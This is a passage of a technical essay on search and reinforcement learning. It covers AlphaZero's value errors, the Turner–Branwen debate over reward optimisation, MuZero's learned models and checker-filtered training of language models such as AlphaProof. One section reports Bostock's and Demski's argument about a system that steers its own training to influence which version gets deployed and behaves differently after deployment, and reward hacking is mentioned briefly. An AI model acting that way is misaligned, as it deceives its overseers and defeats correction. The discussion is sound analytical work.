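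For the larger games, Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero play the move its search ranked lowest, and collected endgame positions with large value errors. They found 10,241 such positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four.

| | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe, misalignment | 1.41 | 0.327 | 76% |
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe, value error | 2.63 | 1.20 | 55% |
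| Connect Four, misalignment | 0.975 | 0.425 | 56.5% |
| Connect Four, value error | 2.36 | 1.29 | 45% |

The test includes these positions because AlphaZero got them wrong, so the comparison favours any other method. The tic-tac-toe results cover the whole game, so they are better evidence that the remedy works. Even with the remedy, the average error in the larger games was above 1, so many of the collected values were still far from correct.

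### A different objective or a lack of skill

A program that loses a won game might be optimizing for something other than winning, or it might lack the skill to win. More search and more finished games help distinguish the two. In the two-state example with a wrong reward, deeper search led the system to the bad outcome sooner, and experience confirmed its value estimates. By contrast, KataGo loses fewer games to the ring attack when it searches more, and after training on rings it can beat the attackers it has already faced. Its estimated chance of winning also collapses once the capture is close, so the estimate still refers to winning. KataGo plays towards positions that its network overrates, as Mennen described, but it shows no general preference for rings, and the attacker has to induce it to build one.

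Seven-heap Nim shows even less sign of a rival goal, because the network rates all the opening moves about equally. The tic-tac-toe program is the most misleading of the three. Anyone who inferred its objective from the value output alone would conclude that it avoids some winning positions, but its moves win them. In all three cases the reward is correct, and the program either estimates values wrongly or fails to learn the right move.

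The passing trick is the one doubtful case. KataGo lost those games under the scoring rule it had trained on, so passing was a mistake by the coded reward. A human opponent would probably have agreed that the stray stones were dead and conceded the game. If KataGo's designers wanted a program that plays Go as people score it, passing was reasonable and the problem was the scoring rule.

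## The dispute over whether AlphaZero optimises its reward

KataGo trained on a correct reward and still misjudges rings of stones, so a correct reward does not guarantee that a program plays for that reward in every position. Alex Turner and Gwern Branwen, who both write about AI safety, disagree about how to describe such programs. Turner holds that AlphaZero does not necessarily optimise its reward, even though the reward shaped its network. Branwen holds that AlphaZero does optimise its reward, because of its search.

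### Turner's argument

In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at recognising rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in the bin. It can learn this without representing or seeking the reward.

Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If a cleaning robot's reward came from a button, a reward optimiser would press the button and leave the rubbish on the floor. He does not expect ordinary training to produce such a robot. Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot receives its reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then seeking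 reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects all earn the same reward.

The convergence theorems seem to contradict Turner, since they guarantee the best policy for the reward. He replies that their conditions do not hold in the real world. Value iteration passes the value of a distant reward back, state by state, until it changes what the system does now. If taking a drug on the far side of the world were rewarding enough, the algorithm would eventually send the system there. But the guarantee requires trying every action in every state. A real agent does not do this, and one that did would soon destroy itself. The two-state system stayed in A because it did not meet this same coverage condition.

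In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods, which do not plan. But in his exchange with Branwen, he applied the same lesson to AlphaZero, which does. He argued that if its network learned in training to assign high value to something that only correlated with the reward, the search would optimise for that instead. His examples are winning, capturing pieces "or something stranger". He grants that a system would be optimising the reward if most of its optimisation came from searching on the reward directly.

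### Branwen's reply

Branwen answers that a tree search, given enough simulations, reaches the actual ends of games and scores every line by its true result, so the network's errors no longer affect the outcome. If the network overvalues captures, the search finds the positions where capturing loses and stops capturing there. He regards the network as a cache, which stores answers so that the search doesn't have to recompute them. Adding a cache to a function does not change which function it computes. The network's estimates also derive from the reward, and training keeps correcting them.

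As evidence, he cites how Go programs give up territory to make a win safer when they are ahead and take large risks when they are behind. Suppose one move gives a 90% chance of winning by about 20 points and another gives a 95% chance of winning by half a point. A program that played for territory would choose the first, but these programs choose the second because their search backs up only wins and losses.

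This is good evidence against territory as the objective. It is weaker evidence that search cancels out the network's errors, since a program that looked one move ahead with an accurate estimate of its winning chances would make the same choice. It also doesn't exclude everything on Turner's list, because the list includes winning. Earlier Monte Carlo programs behaved the same way. They finished each simulation with random moves to the end of the game, so their searches used actual results, which is close to the case that Turner grants.

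The two had already disagreed in the comments on *Non myopia stories*, where Branwen quoted Turner as saying that planning algorithms "do optimize the reward". Turner replied that he had been discussing two specific algorithms very different from AlphaZero. Another participant pointed to the attacks on Go programs as a sign that learned values are not accurate enough for planning to find the best outcome. Branwen answered that programs without planning tend to be even more vulnerable. That may be so, but KataGo lost most of its games to the ring attack even with very long searches.

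### What an unlimited search would find

Branwen's claim about the limit goes back to Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who introduced the search method UCT in 2006. At each position, UCT takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

with the symbols as in AlphaZero's rule, but without a prior. They claimed to prove that it finds the best move as the number of simulations grows.

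Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, show that the original proof is incomplete. The logarithm in the exploration bonus relies on large deviations of the average reward becoming exponentially rare. But the values returned for a move depend on choices further down the tree, which change as the search learns. The proof applied a lemma that needs a kind of independence these values lack. Other researchers had already found that the exponential rate fails even for a single repeated choice with independent rewards.

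Shah and colleagues repair the result with a larger bonus, proportional to N^(1/4)/√n. After a million visits to a position and 100 to one of its moves, the two bonuses are about 0.37 and 3.2, leaving constants aside. AlphaGo Zero's bonus, which grows with √N/n, is closer in form to the corrected rule than to the original. For a search of fixed depth H with n simulations, they prove that

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V_n(s)] - V^*(s)\,\right| \le \gamma^H \varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2})$$

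where ε₀ is the largest error in the values at the ends of the search. More simulations shrink only the second term. The first shrinks with depth, as in the bounds for exact lookahead, so a shallow search can keep much of the network's largest error however long it runs. The theorem covers a single decision-maker with a discount below 1. AlphaZero does not discount, so the factor γ^H would stay at 1 at every depth, and errors at the ends of the search would not shrink until the tree reached the end of the game.

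AlphaZero's tree has no fixed depth, and for a finite game this argument supports Branwen. The bonus for a rarely tried move grows without limit, so at every position the search eventually tries every move with a positive prior. The search runs the network only once on each position, so a game tree with K unfinished positions can supply at most K network estimates, and every other simulation returns the actual result of a finished game. As the number of simulations grows, the share that return estimates falls to zero, and so does the share of visits to each inferior move. Working back from the end of the game, the average at each position therefore approaches its value under perfect play.

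### How far a real search is from the limit

An empty Go board has 361 opening moves and 129,960 two-move sequences, excluding passes, so AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations cannot try every reply to every opening move. The search follows promising lines much further than two moves, but early in the game it almost never reaches the end, so its values come almost entirely from the network. Even in seven-heap Nim, a far smaller game, millions of simulations did not identify the winning moves.

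Late in a game, search can come close to the limit. Tic-tac-toe with five empty squares has at most 120 ways to continue to a full board, so a few hundred simulations can cover most of the possible results. The same program can therefore base its search on actual results near the end of a game and on learned estimates near the beginning. The bound of Shah and colleagues cannot be used to calculate how many simulations are enough for a particular position, because its second term contains unspecified constants. In the worst case, the number of simulations UCT needs grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

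Branwen can also appeal to training, which carries the results of one search into the next. Shah and colleagues also prove that the values learned in a training loop of this kind converge to the optimal ones. Their loop picks states at random, estimates their values by search, and gives every other state the average of the estimates near it. Each round reduces the error. The proof requires that the random states cover the whole state space evenly and that similar states have similar values.

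AlphaZero trains on the positions that its own play reaches, and in Go a single stone can turn a win into a loss. The number of samples needed for an error of ε also rises steeply with the number of dimensions d that describe a state, growing roughly as ε^−(d+4). Halving the error takes 64 times as many samples with two dimensions and 16,384 times as many with ten. With one dimension for each point of a Go board, the factor would be about 10^110. No general method could do much better on this class of problems, since the known lower bound grows as ε^−(d+2). AlphaZero's success in Go must depend on structure that the theorem does not use, so the theorem cannot guarantee that the program corrects a particular mistake.

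### Games in which more search gives worse moves

When search is finite, more of it does not always bring the program closer to the best move. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) built games in which UCT chooses well after a short search but worse after a longer one.

Every position in these games is a win for one of the two players. If the player to move is losing, all moves lose. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, the critical rate. At a rate of 0, every move keeps the win, and at a rate of 1, only one does. Nguyen and Ramanujan used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the rate in real chess positions, and found it above 0.9 in roughly 40–50% of those they sampled.

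They generated 500 games for each setting, with a maximum depth of 50 moves so that the search would rarely reach the end. The main experiments used critical rates of 0.9 and 1, three different numbers of moves per position and five values of the exploration constant c. To imitate a realistic evaluation, they drew each position's score from the distribution of Stockfish's scores for won or lost chess positions. They then compared how often UCT chose a correct first move after 10 simulations and after up to 100,000.

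At a critical rate of 1, more search made the choice worse in every setting. At 0.9 this happened mostly when there were many moves per position and the search explored widely, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Games 200 and 2,000 moves deep gave similar results at a rate of 1, as did scores taken from an Othello program.

The averaging causes this. The table gives the share of later positions that are wins for the player to move, assuming a critical rate of 1, two moves per position, and one winning move and one losing move for that player.

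| Further moves | After the winning move | After the losing move | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% | 1.6 |

The difference halves with every further move. A search that spreads its visits evenly puts most of them at the deepest level, where the two moves look almost the same. With b moves per position and a critical rate g, the difference is multiplied at each level by 1 − g(1 − 1/b). For two moves and a rate of 0.5, this factor is 0.75. That leaves a difference of 18 points after six moves, which helps explain why the effect nearly vanished there.

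Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that the effect can occur even when every position is evaluated perfectly. Their proof requires a critical rate of 1 and an exploration constant of at least √(N³/(2 log N)) for a search of N simulations. For 100 simulations that is about 330, a very large bonus when all values lie between 0 and 1. Much smaller constants were enough in the experiments.

These results count against inferring how a search of ordinary length behaves from how it behaves in the limit. They do not support Turner's positive suggestion, because UCT in these games becomes worse at identifying the better move but does not optimise a rival goal. AlphaZero's priors also concentrate its visits on a few moves, which should weaken the effect. UCT showed little or no sign of the effect in an older family of artificial games, and KataGo defended better against the ring attack when it searched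 more.

### Observations that would separate the two views

Branwen later suggested a test in an answer to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. A simple network chooses between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. After training, the experimenter freezes the network's weights and moves the reward to the right lever. The network keeps choosing left, so it was not optimising the reward. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input chooses left perhaps five times and then switches to the right lever, even though its weights are also frozen. Since the same policy-gradient method can train both networks, a method that does no planning can still produce a policy that follows the reward.

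One could apply the test to AlphaZero by freezing the network and reversing the rule that scores finished games, so that the loser wins. If Branwen is right about searches of practical length, the program should start playing to lose, whereas if Turner is right, it should keep seeking the positions its network learned to rate highly. The proof for unlimited search suggests that the answer would change during the game. With 50 unfinished positions left in the game tree, at least 1,550 of 1,600 simulations would reach a finished game and return a result under the new rule, so the program would follow that rule. In the opening, hardly any simulations would reach a finished game, so the program would still play by the old rule.

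A second test would examine the network's errors. If the network had learned to value captures, it should overrate positions with captures across many kinds of game, and the program should choose moves that lead to them even when better moves are available. Scattered errors would show only a lack of skill. If Branwen is right about correction, training on games in which captures lose should remove the preference. If the preference remained after that training, the result would support Turner's view.

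Part of the dispute is about words. In chess and Go, AlphaZero gets the reward exactly when it wins, so Turner's choice between reward and task never arises, and "it optimises winning" and "it optimises the reward" imply the same moves. Turner and Branwen also mean different things by "the system". Branwen includes the training process, which goes on correcting the network, whereas Turner means the trained player, which may have stopped learning. Branwen later narrowed this gap. He had written that the reward eventually corrects the network ("the dog wags the tail, sooner or later"), but he now accepts that the outer process may have ended or be too slow to matter, in which case the network can go uncorrected indefinitely. He also says that no sharp line separates systems that optimise reward from those that do not.

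The remaining question is how much of a given decision comes from actual results and how much from learned estimates. One answer in the same discussion is that AlphaZero optimises a mixture of the two. This description fits the original AlphaGo best, because it combined its value network with quick games played out to the end. AlphaZero dropped those playouts, so the share of actual results in its decisions depends on how close the game is to finishing.

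### A value function that assumes one temperature

Even an exact value function predicts reward only for a particular way of choosing actions. J Bostock used this fact in a toy argument in January 2025. Suppose a system chooses actions at random but favours those that lead to states of higher value, with a parameter β that sets how strongly. A high β corresponds to a low temperature, which means less randomness. If action a leads to state s_a, and there are no rewards along the way, a value function that is consistent with this rule satisfies

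$$V(s) = \frac{\sum_a V(s_a)\,e^{\beta V(s_a)}}{\sum_a e^{\beta V(s_a)}}$$

If two actions lead to final states worth 1 and 0, a system with β = 2 chooses the better action 88% of the time, so V(s) = 0.88. If it then acts with β = 1, it chooses the better action 73% of the time and receives 0.73 on average, so the learned value is too high by 0.15. Raising the temperature (lowering β) always makes the learned value too high unless all the actions are equally good, because the derivative of the average with respect to β is the variance of the values, which is otherwise positive.

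AlphaZero has a mismatch in the other direction, because it samples its early moves in self-play, while a program in a match would normally play its best move throughout. This would make the learned values too low for a single decision-maker, but in a game both players are less random in a match than in self-play, so the net effect on a position's value is unclear.

Bostock applied the argument to a system that does not care what happens during training and wants only to influence which version of itself its developers deploy. Such a system cares about its actions because of how training on them will change its values. If its value function assumes β = 2 but training samples its actions with β = 1, it will steer those changes less well than it expects. Bostock conjectured that such training would therefore tend not to produce deceptive value functions of this kind, but warned that the argument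 was probably wrong in some important way.

Abram Demski questioned how the mismatch could arise, since training at one temperature should make the value function consistent with that temperature. The mismatch would require a special first phase of training at β = 2, followed by a second at β = 1. He added that a higher temperature hurts every skill that needs a long run of good choices, whether the system is deceiving its trainers or doing useful work. If each choice has an 88% chance of being correct, the probability of ten correct choices in a row is 28%. At 73% per choice, it is only 4%.

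Demski accepted the conclusion if the assumptions hold exactly, but objected mainly that real training would satisfy them only approximately. A system that had seen an unlikely series of its own actions could infer that the temperature had changed. If its value function was slightly inconsistent in such rare states, it could behave well there and differently after deployment. Bostock thought training was unlikely to produce such a contrived value function. Demski replied that even small departures from the assumptions would quickly make the argument fail.

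## MuZero and search inside a learned model

AlphaZero's value estimates may be wrong, but its search always computes the correct position after each move because the program contains the rules. Most problems outside board games don't come with such rules. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns a model from experience and searches inside it. Its training loop therefore no longer guarantees another condition of the policy improvement theorem, that the lookahead uses a correct model.

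*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

### Three learned functions

AlphaZero uses the rules to find the next position, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. In place of the rules, MuZero has three functions, all parts of one neural network:

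- The representation function h turns recent observations, such as the board or the last 32 screen images, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

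The search runs h once, at the root. Each simulation then chooses actions by nearly the same rule as in AlphaZero until it reaches one it has not tried, and runs g and f once to add a new hidden state to the tree. It passes back the predicted rewards along the path plus the discounted value of the new state. MuZero checks move legality only at the root, and its search can continue past the end of a game.

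An unlimited AlphaZero search would eventually base its choice on the actual results of finished games. This is not true of MuZero, because its search returns only predictions, however long it runs.

In training, MuZero encodes the first observation from a recorded stretch of play with h, then feeds the next five actions into g one at a time. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the observed reward, the move probabilities with the visit shares from the search, and the value with a value target. No term compares the hidden state with the real state, so the network can leave out anything that does not help these predictions.

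### How much of the value target is observed

In board games, the value target is the final result, as in AlphaZero. An Atari game can last 108,000 frames, so there MuZero uses an n-step return that ends in an estimate:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

Here u is an observed reward, and ν is the value that the search computed for the state reached n steps later. Schrittwieser and colleagues used n = 10 and a discount of 0.997.

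Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the discount is 0.997. The true value is 1/0.003, or about 333.3. The ten observed rewards contribute 9.9 to the target, and the final term contributes 0.970 × 333.3, or about 323.5, so the system's own estimate makes up 97% of the target. If the search value is 10% too high, the target is 365.7 instead of 333.3, so the ten real rewards reduce the error only from 33.3 to 32.3. Observed rewards would make up half of the target only if it included about 231 of them.

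Efroni and colleagues recommended bootstrapping the value target from a search value, because a short evaluation that bootstraps from an old estimate can make errors grow. But their proof assumes that the search uses the true model, and MuZero computes its search value, ν, with a learned one.

### Models that are right only for some policies

A model can ignore most of the world and still be good enough for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) formalize this idea in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They use the Bellman update, which is the right-hand side of a policy's Bellman equation with any function that assigns a number to each state in place of the value function. Given a set of policies and a set of such functions, a learned model is value equivalent to the environment if it produces the same update as the environment for every policy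 and function in those sets. Such a model of a video game may get the scenery wrong if the scenery never affects the score. Adding policies or functions can rule out more models, and if the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model qualifies. In experiments with models too small to represent everything, Grimm and colleagues obtained better policies from models trained for value equivalence than from models trained to predict the next state.

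*Proper Value Equivalence*, a follow-up by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), requires only that the model give each policy in the set its true value function. If the model does so for every deterministic policy, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The paper also argues that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in these value functions.

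The guarantee can fail if even one policy is missing from the set. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may assign it any value, and the planner may not choose it. MuZero learns from the actions it has already taken, but its search is meant to find a policy it has not yet followed.

The earlier two-state problem shows how this happens. Staying in A gives 1 per step, moving to B gives 2 per step from then on, and the discount is 0.9. A model trained only on staying can correctly predict that staying is worth 10, while its prediction for B is arbitrary. If it predicts 0.5 per step in B, moving looks worth 4.5 and the system stays in A. When only the value of B was wrong, a three-step search escaped A because it counted B's true rewards. Here the search uses the model's incorrect rewards for B, so the system stays in A however deep it searches.

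### Testing the model on unfamiliar policies

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how quickly MuZero's model becomes unreliable away from its training data. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout.

They first evaluated the policy that had collected the data. The model predicted its rewards over the next few steps almost exactly, but the error grew as the horizon approached the number of steps used in training, which was ten in the first two tasks and five in Breakout. They then evaluated every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and every sequence of four in the other tasks. In all three tasks and throughout training, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

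When models saved at one point in training were used to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points, each model was most accurate for the policy of its own time. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. A deeper search does not help here, because it cannot find a better policy if the model predicts a low value for it.

He and colleagues then tested planning with the learned model. They first replaced the value network with random play inside the model and gave every action the same prior probability. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. When they restored the learned priors, planning improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though far less than it did with the true dynamics. In Breakout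 it brought no improvement.

This test is harsher than normal use of MuZero. In Lunar Lander, the random play could run for 128 steps through a model that was unrolled for only ten steps during training. The complete agents, with their value networks, played much better with search than without it in all three tasks.

### What search contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied the separate effects of MuZero's uses of search by disabling them. They trained MuZero on eight tasks: two Atari games, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go and three simulated control tasks. They trained each variant ten times per task and scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

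| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (the model looks one step ahead to compute policy targets) | 46.7% |
| Policy targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions in training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, from better targets and better data. When Hamrick and colleagues varied only the test-time search of fully trained agents, the agents scored 7.4 percentage points higher with the usual search than with none. That comparison left out Go, one of the two tasks in which test-time search helped most.

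Searching longer than in training made the agents slightly worse. With 625 simulations per move instead of the usual number (50 in most tasks), the median score was 4.7 points lower. Accumulating errors in the model's predictions may be a cause, but replacing the model with the real simulator added only about 2 points, so the model was not the only limit.

Breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn without priors, made performance collapse, even with the real simulator. The simulator's predictions are correct, so the fault must lie in the value network, which Hamrick and colleagues think misjudges states that follow unlikely actions. MuZero's usual search mostly avoids those states because its priors favour familiar actions. Jinke He and colleagues found that the priors also protect against errors in the model. In Cart Pole, simulations guided by the priors had smaller value errors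 than simulations with equal priors.

This protection should weaken as the search gets longer. In the analysis by Grill and colleagues, the penalty for departing from the priors shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so it is 28% as strong after 625 simulations as after 50. This weakening may explain part of the decline, although Hamrick and colleagues did not test that.

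Long searches in a learned model can work well. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds, and it still matched AlphaZero, which uses a perfect model, when both searched for 10 seconds. In Atari, scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations, probably because the learned model was less accurate than in Go.

### How search exploits errors in the model

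A search compares many plans and takes the one with the highest predicted return, so it tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 1 and the model predicts this exactly. Every unfamiliar plan is worth 0, but the predictions for these plans have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The search chooses wrongly 16% of the time with one unfamiliar plan, 82% of the time with ten, and almost always with a hundred. A wider search is more likely to include a plan that the model greatly overrates, even though the model's average error stays the same.

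*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tested planners' choices by carrying out the action sequences they had considered. On a maze task with a small search, the final candidates included a successful sequence in 90.3% of episodes, but the best-scoring sequence succeeded in only 56.2%. These planners score a plan by how close its predicted outcome is to an image of the goal, so the failures may come from the scoring as well as the predictions. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) cites a clearer case from Boney and colleagues, who found that the true return fell as planning continued while the predicted return stayed high.

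A few wrong predictions can cause most of the error in a learned model's predicted return. In the Atari game Seaquest, *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) removed almost all of this error by correcting three predicted steps around a reward, while correcting three random steps removed little. However, *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a control task, probably because its planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

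*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, and derives a "safe horizon" within which planning can avoid a weaker form of it. It also connects the problem to reward hacking, where a policy scores well on the coded reward but badly on the intended objective. However, experience can expose a model's mistakes, as it can value errors, but it cannot reveal that the reward itself is wrong.

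### Fresh experience and stored data

In the two-state problem, suppose the model predicts a reward of 3 per step in B, where the true reward is now 0.5. The system estimates that moving to B is worth 27, so it moves, and the rewards it receives there correct the model, just as they corrected an overestimated value.

This correction does not happen if the system learns only from a stored record of staying in A. The search still rates moving to B above staying, and the policy network learns to move, but no visit to B ever enters the data. The error also inflates the estimated value of A. A target with ten recorded rewards of 1 and a final search value of 27 comes to 6.5 + 9.4 = 15.9 after discounting, although staying is worth 10 and moving only 4.5. The observed part of the target is correct, and further training on the same record cannot reveal the mistake.

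Reanalyze is a variant of MuZero that trains repeatedly on old data. It reruns the search on past states with the latest network to produce new targets, but keeps the recorded rewards. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) applied it to stored data alone, under the name MuZero Unplugged. MuZero Unplugged outperformed earlier methods on a standard set of Atari and control tasks without any special treatment for stored data. The missing correction therefore does not always prevent good performance, and it should matter less when the data covers a wide range of behaviour.

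*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) investigates whether MuZero Unplugged does badly when data coverage is limited or the environment is random. The paper's method replaces the tree search with an estimate based on one step of the model, and outperformed MuZero Unplugged by 43% on Atari. Predicting only one step gives errors less room to build up, though this may not explain the whole gain.

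### Allowing for uncertainty

MuZero has no explicit measure of how uncertain its predictions are. If a program has one, it can adjust each predicted reward r̂ by an uncertainty u with a weight λ:

$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda u$$

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes two methods for learning from stored data, MOPO and MOReL, which between them subtract a penalty of this kind or stop a simulated run when it leaves the region that the data cover. With a penalty of 2, the false prediction of 3 in B becomes 1, moving looks worth 9, and the system correctly stays in A. But if B really gives 2 and the model predicts this correctly, a penalty of 1 keeps the system in A, where it earns 10 instead of the 18 it would earn by moving.

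When the system can collect new data, a bonus for uncertainty may work better than a penalty, because it leads the system to test what it does not know. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, carry uncertainty through the search tree for this purpose. Their program solved versions of Deep Sea, a standard test of exploration, that ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero agents were practically unable to solve.

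A search can use many possible models instead of adding a bonus or a penalty. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) samples models according to their current probability during a tree search. A plan that succeeds only under one unlikely model then gets a low average value. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this approach to stored data. All these methods depend on a good measure of uncertainty. A common measure is the disagreement among several models, but models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

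Recent planners also keep the search close to familiar actions, which MuZero's priors do as a side effect. *Back on Track* (2026) samples a robot's candidate plans around the action its existing policy recommends, with variations modelled on the training data. This reduced exploitation of the model but did not eliminate it. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (2026) uses a learned prior in its tree search to stay within the range of behaviour that the model's data support. Narrowing that range limits how much a search can improve on the policies that produced the data.

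## Language models trained on search results that a checker confirms

MuZero's search evaluates plans using only its model's predictions, so it can choose a bad plan whose value the model overestimates. Mathematics and programming allow a more reliable test, because a computer can often check a finished answer. This makes it possible to use expert iteration with a language model as the policy. The model generates many answers to a problem, or a tree of partial answers, and a checker accepts or rejects the finished ones. Training makes the accepted answers more likely, and the retrained model starts the next round.

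The checker usually compares an answer with a known solution or runs unit tests, which try code on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that such checkers need problems whose answers someone already knows or can specify, and that many give only one verdict at the end, which doesn't show where a solution went wrong.

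*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one round of this filtering in the training of a reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem from a partly trained model and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 training examples. When no simple rule could check an answer, a second language model compared it with a reference answer.

### What filtering does to the model

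Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time. In 16 attempts, it has an 81% chance (1 − 0.9^16) of finding at least one right answer. The checker keeps only right answers, so a model that learned to reproduce them exactly would go from 10% to 100% on that problem in one round. This improvement could be pure memorisation. Any gain on new problems depends on what the right answers have in common.

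Suppose the model's 10% success rate comes from two ways of working. On 20% of attempts it works carefully and is right 30% of the time. On the other 80% it guesses and is right 5% of the time. Careful work then accounts for 60% of the accepted answers. If training reproduces this share, the model works carefully 60% of the time and solves 20% of new problems of the same kind. After two more rounds of training, the success rate rises to 27.5% and then 29.5%.

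In general, let π(m) be the share of attempts that use method m, f(m) the method's success rate, and p the overall success rate. After one round of exact filtering,

$$\pi'(m) = \frac{\pi(m)\,f(m)}{p}, \qquad p' = p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{p}$$

where Var(f) is the variance of the success rate across attempts. A variance is never negative, so with a correct checker and enough samples, filtering is a policy improvement operator for these problems. Progress stops when all the methods still in use succeed equally often. In the example the loop converges to 30%, the success rate of careful work, even if a better method exists, because a method that the model never uses keeps a share of zero.

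If the model never solves a problem (p = 0), the checker rejects every attempt, so training receives no examples from that problem and the model does not learn from it. Very rare successes are nearly as unhelpful. At a success rate of 0.1%, a batch of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a right answer. DeepSeek's finished model solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American school competition on a single attempt, and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. Even with 64 attempts, one problem in ten would have supplied no examples.

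Tree search can make rare successes more frequent. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only one complete attempt in 1,024 succeeds. A search that could recognise a right step immediately would need about two tries per step, or 20 in all. But the checker judges only finished answers, so the search needs another way to judge unfinished ones.

### AlphaProof

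AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which mathematical statements and their proofs are computer code. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how it adapts AlphaZero's loop. A state consists of what AlphaProof may assume and what it still has to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command that Lean carries out to produce the next state. Each tactic has a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into parts, AlphaProof must prove them all, and the longest part determines the return, so parts that take three and seven tactics give a return of −7.

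AlphaProof uses a network with 3 billion parameters that reads the proof state, proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. The search chooses among the proposed tactics by a rule close to AlphaZero's. A tactic can be any string of text, so the search cannot list them all. It samples several from the network and later samples more at states it visits often. When a goal splits, the search favours the part that looks hardest. AlphaProof has no opponent and can return to any earlier state, so it keeps one tree for the whole attempt instead of committing to a move and searching again.

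AlphaProof's network first learned from general text and code, then from about 300,000 steps in human proofs. For the main training loop, a version of Google's language model Gemini translated about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, including many alternative translations of the same problem. For each statement, AlphaProof chose at random whether to attempt a proof or a disproof. Only the steps of successful proofs and disproofs entered the training data, so the policy learned from the tactics they used rather than from the share of search visits each move received, as in AlphaZero.

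AlphaProof's value estimates are also trained on confirmed search results. If every attempt from a state fails, that state provides no value target, even if the network wrongly rates it as promising. A lost game would correct such an overestimate in AlphaZero, but in AlphaProof it wastes search time without producing an example that directly corrects it.

A scheduler gives priority to new statements and to those that AlphaProof proves only some of the time. It lowers the priority of statements that AlphaProof always proves or keeps failing to prove, and allows a longer search after failures. The filtering formula supports these priorities, because attempts that all succeed or all fail have no variance to use.

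If a problem remains unsolved, AlphaProof runs the loop again on variants of it. Gemini writes simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and other programs make systematic changes to the statement. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each problem. AlphaProof may solve some of them, and what it learns from them can help it solve the original. The table shows the share of problems solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. A chip-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

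| Method | Average computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
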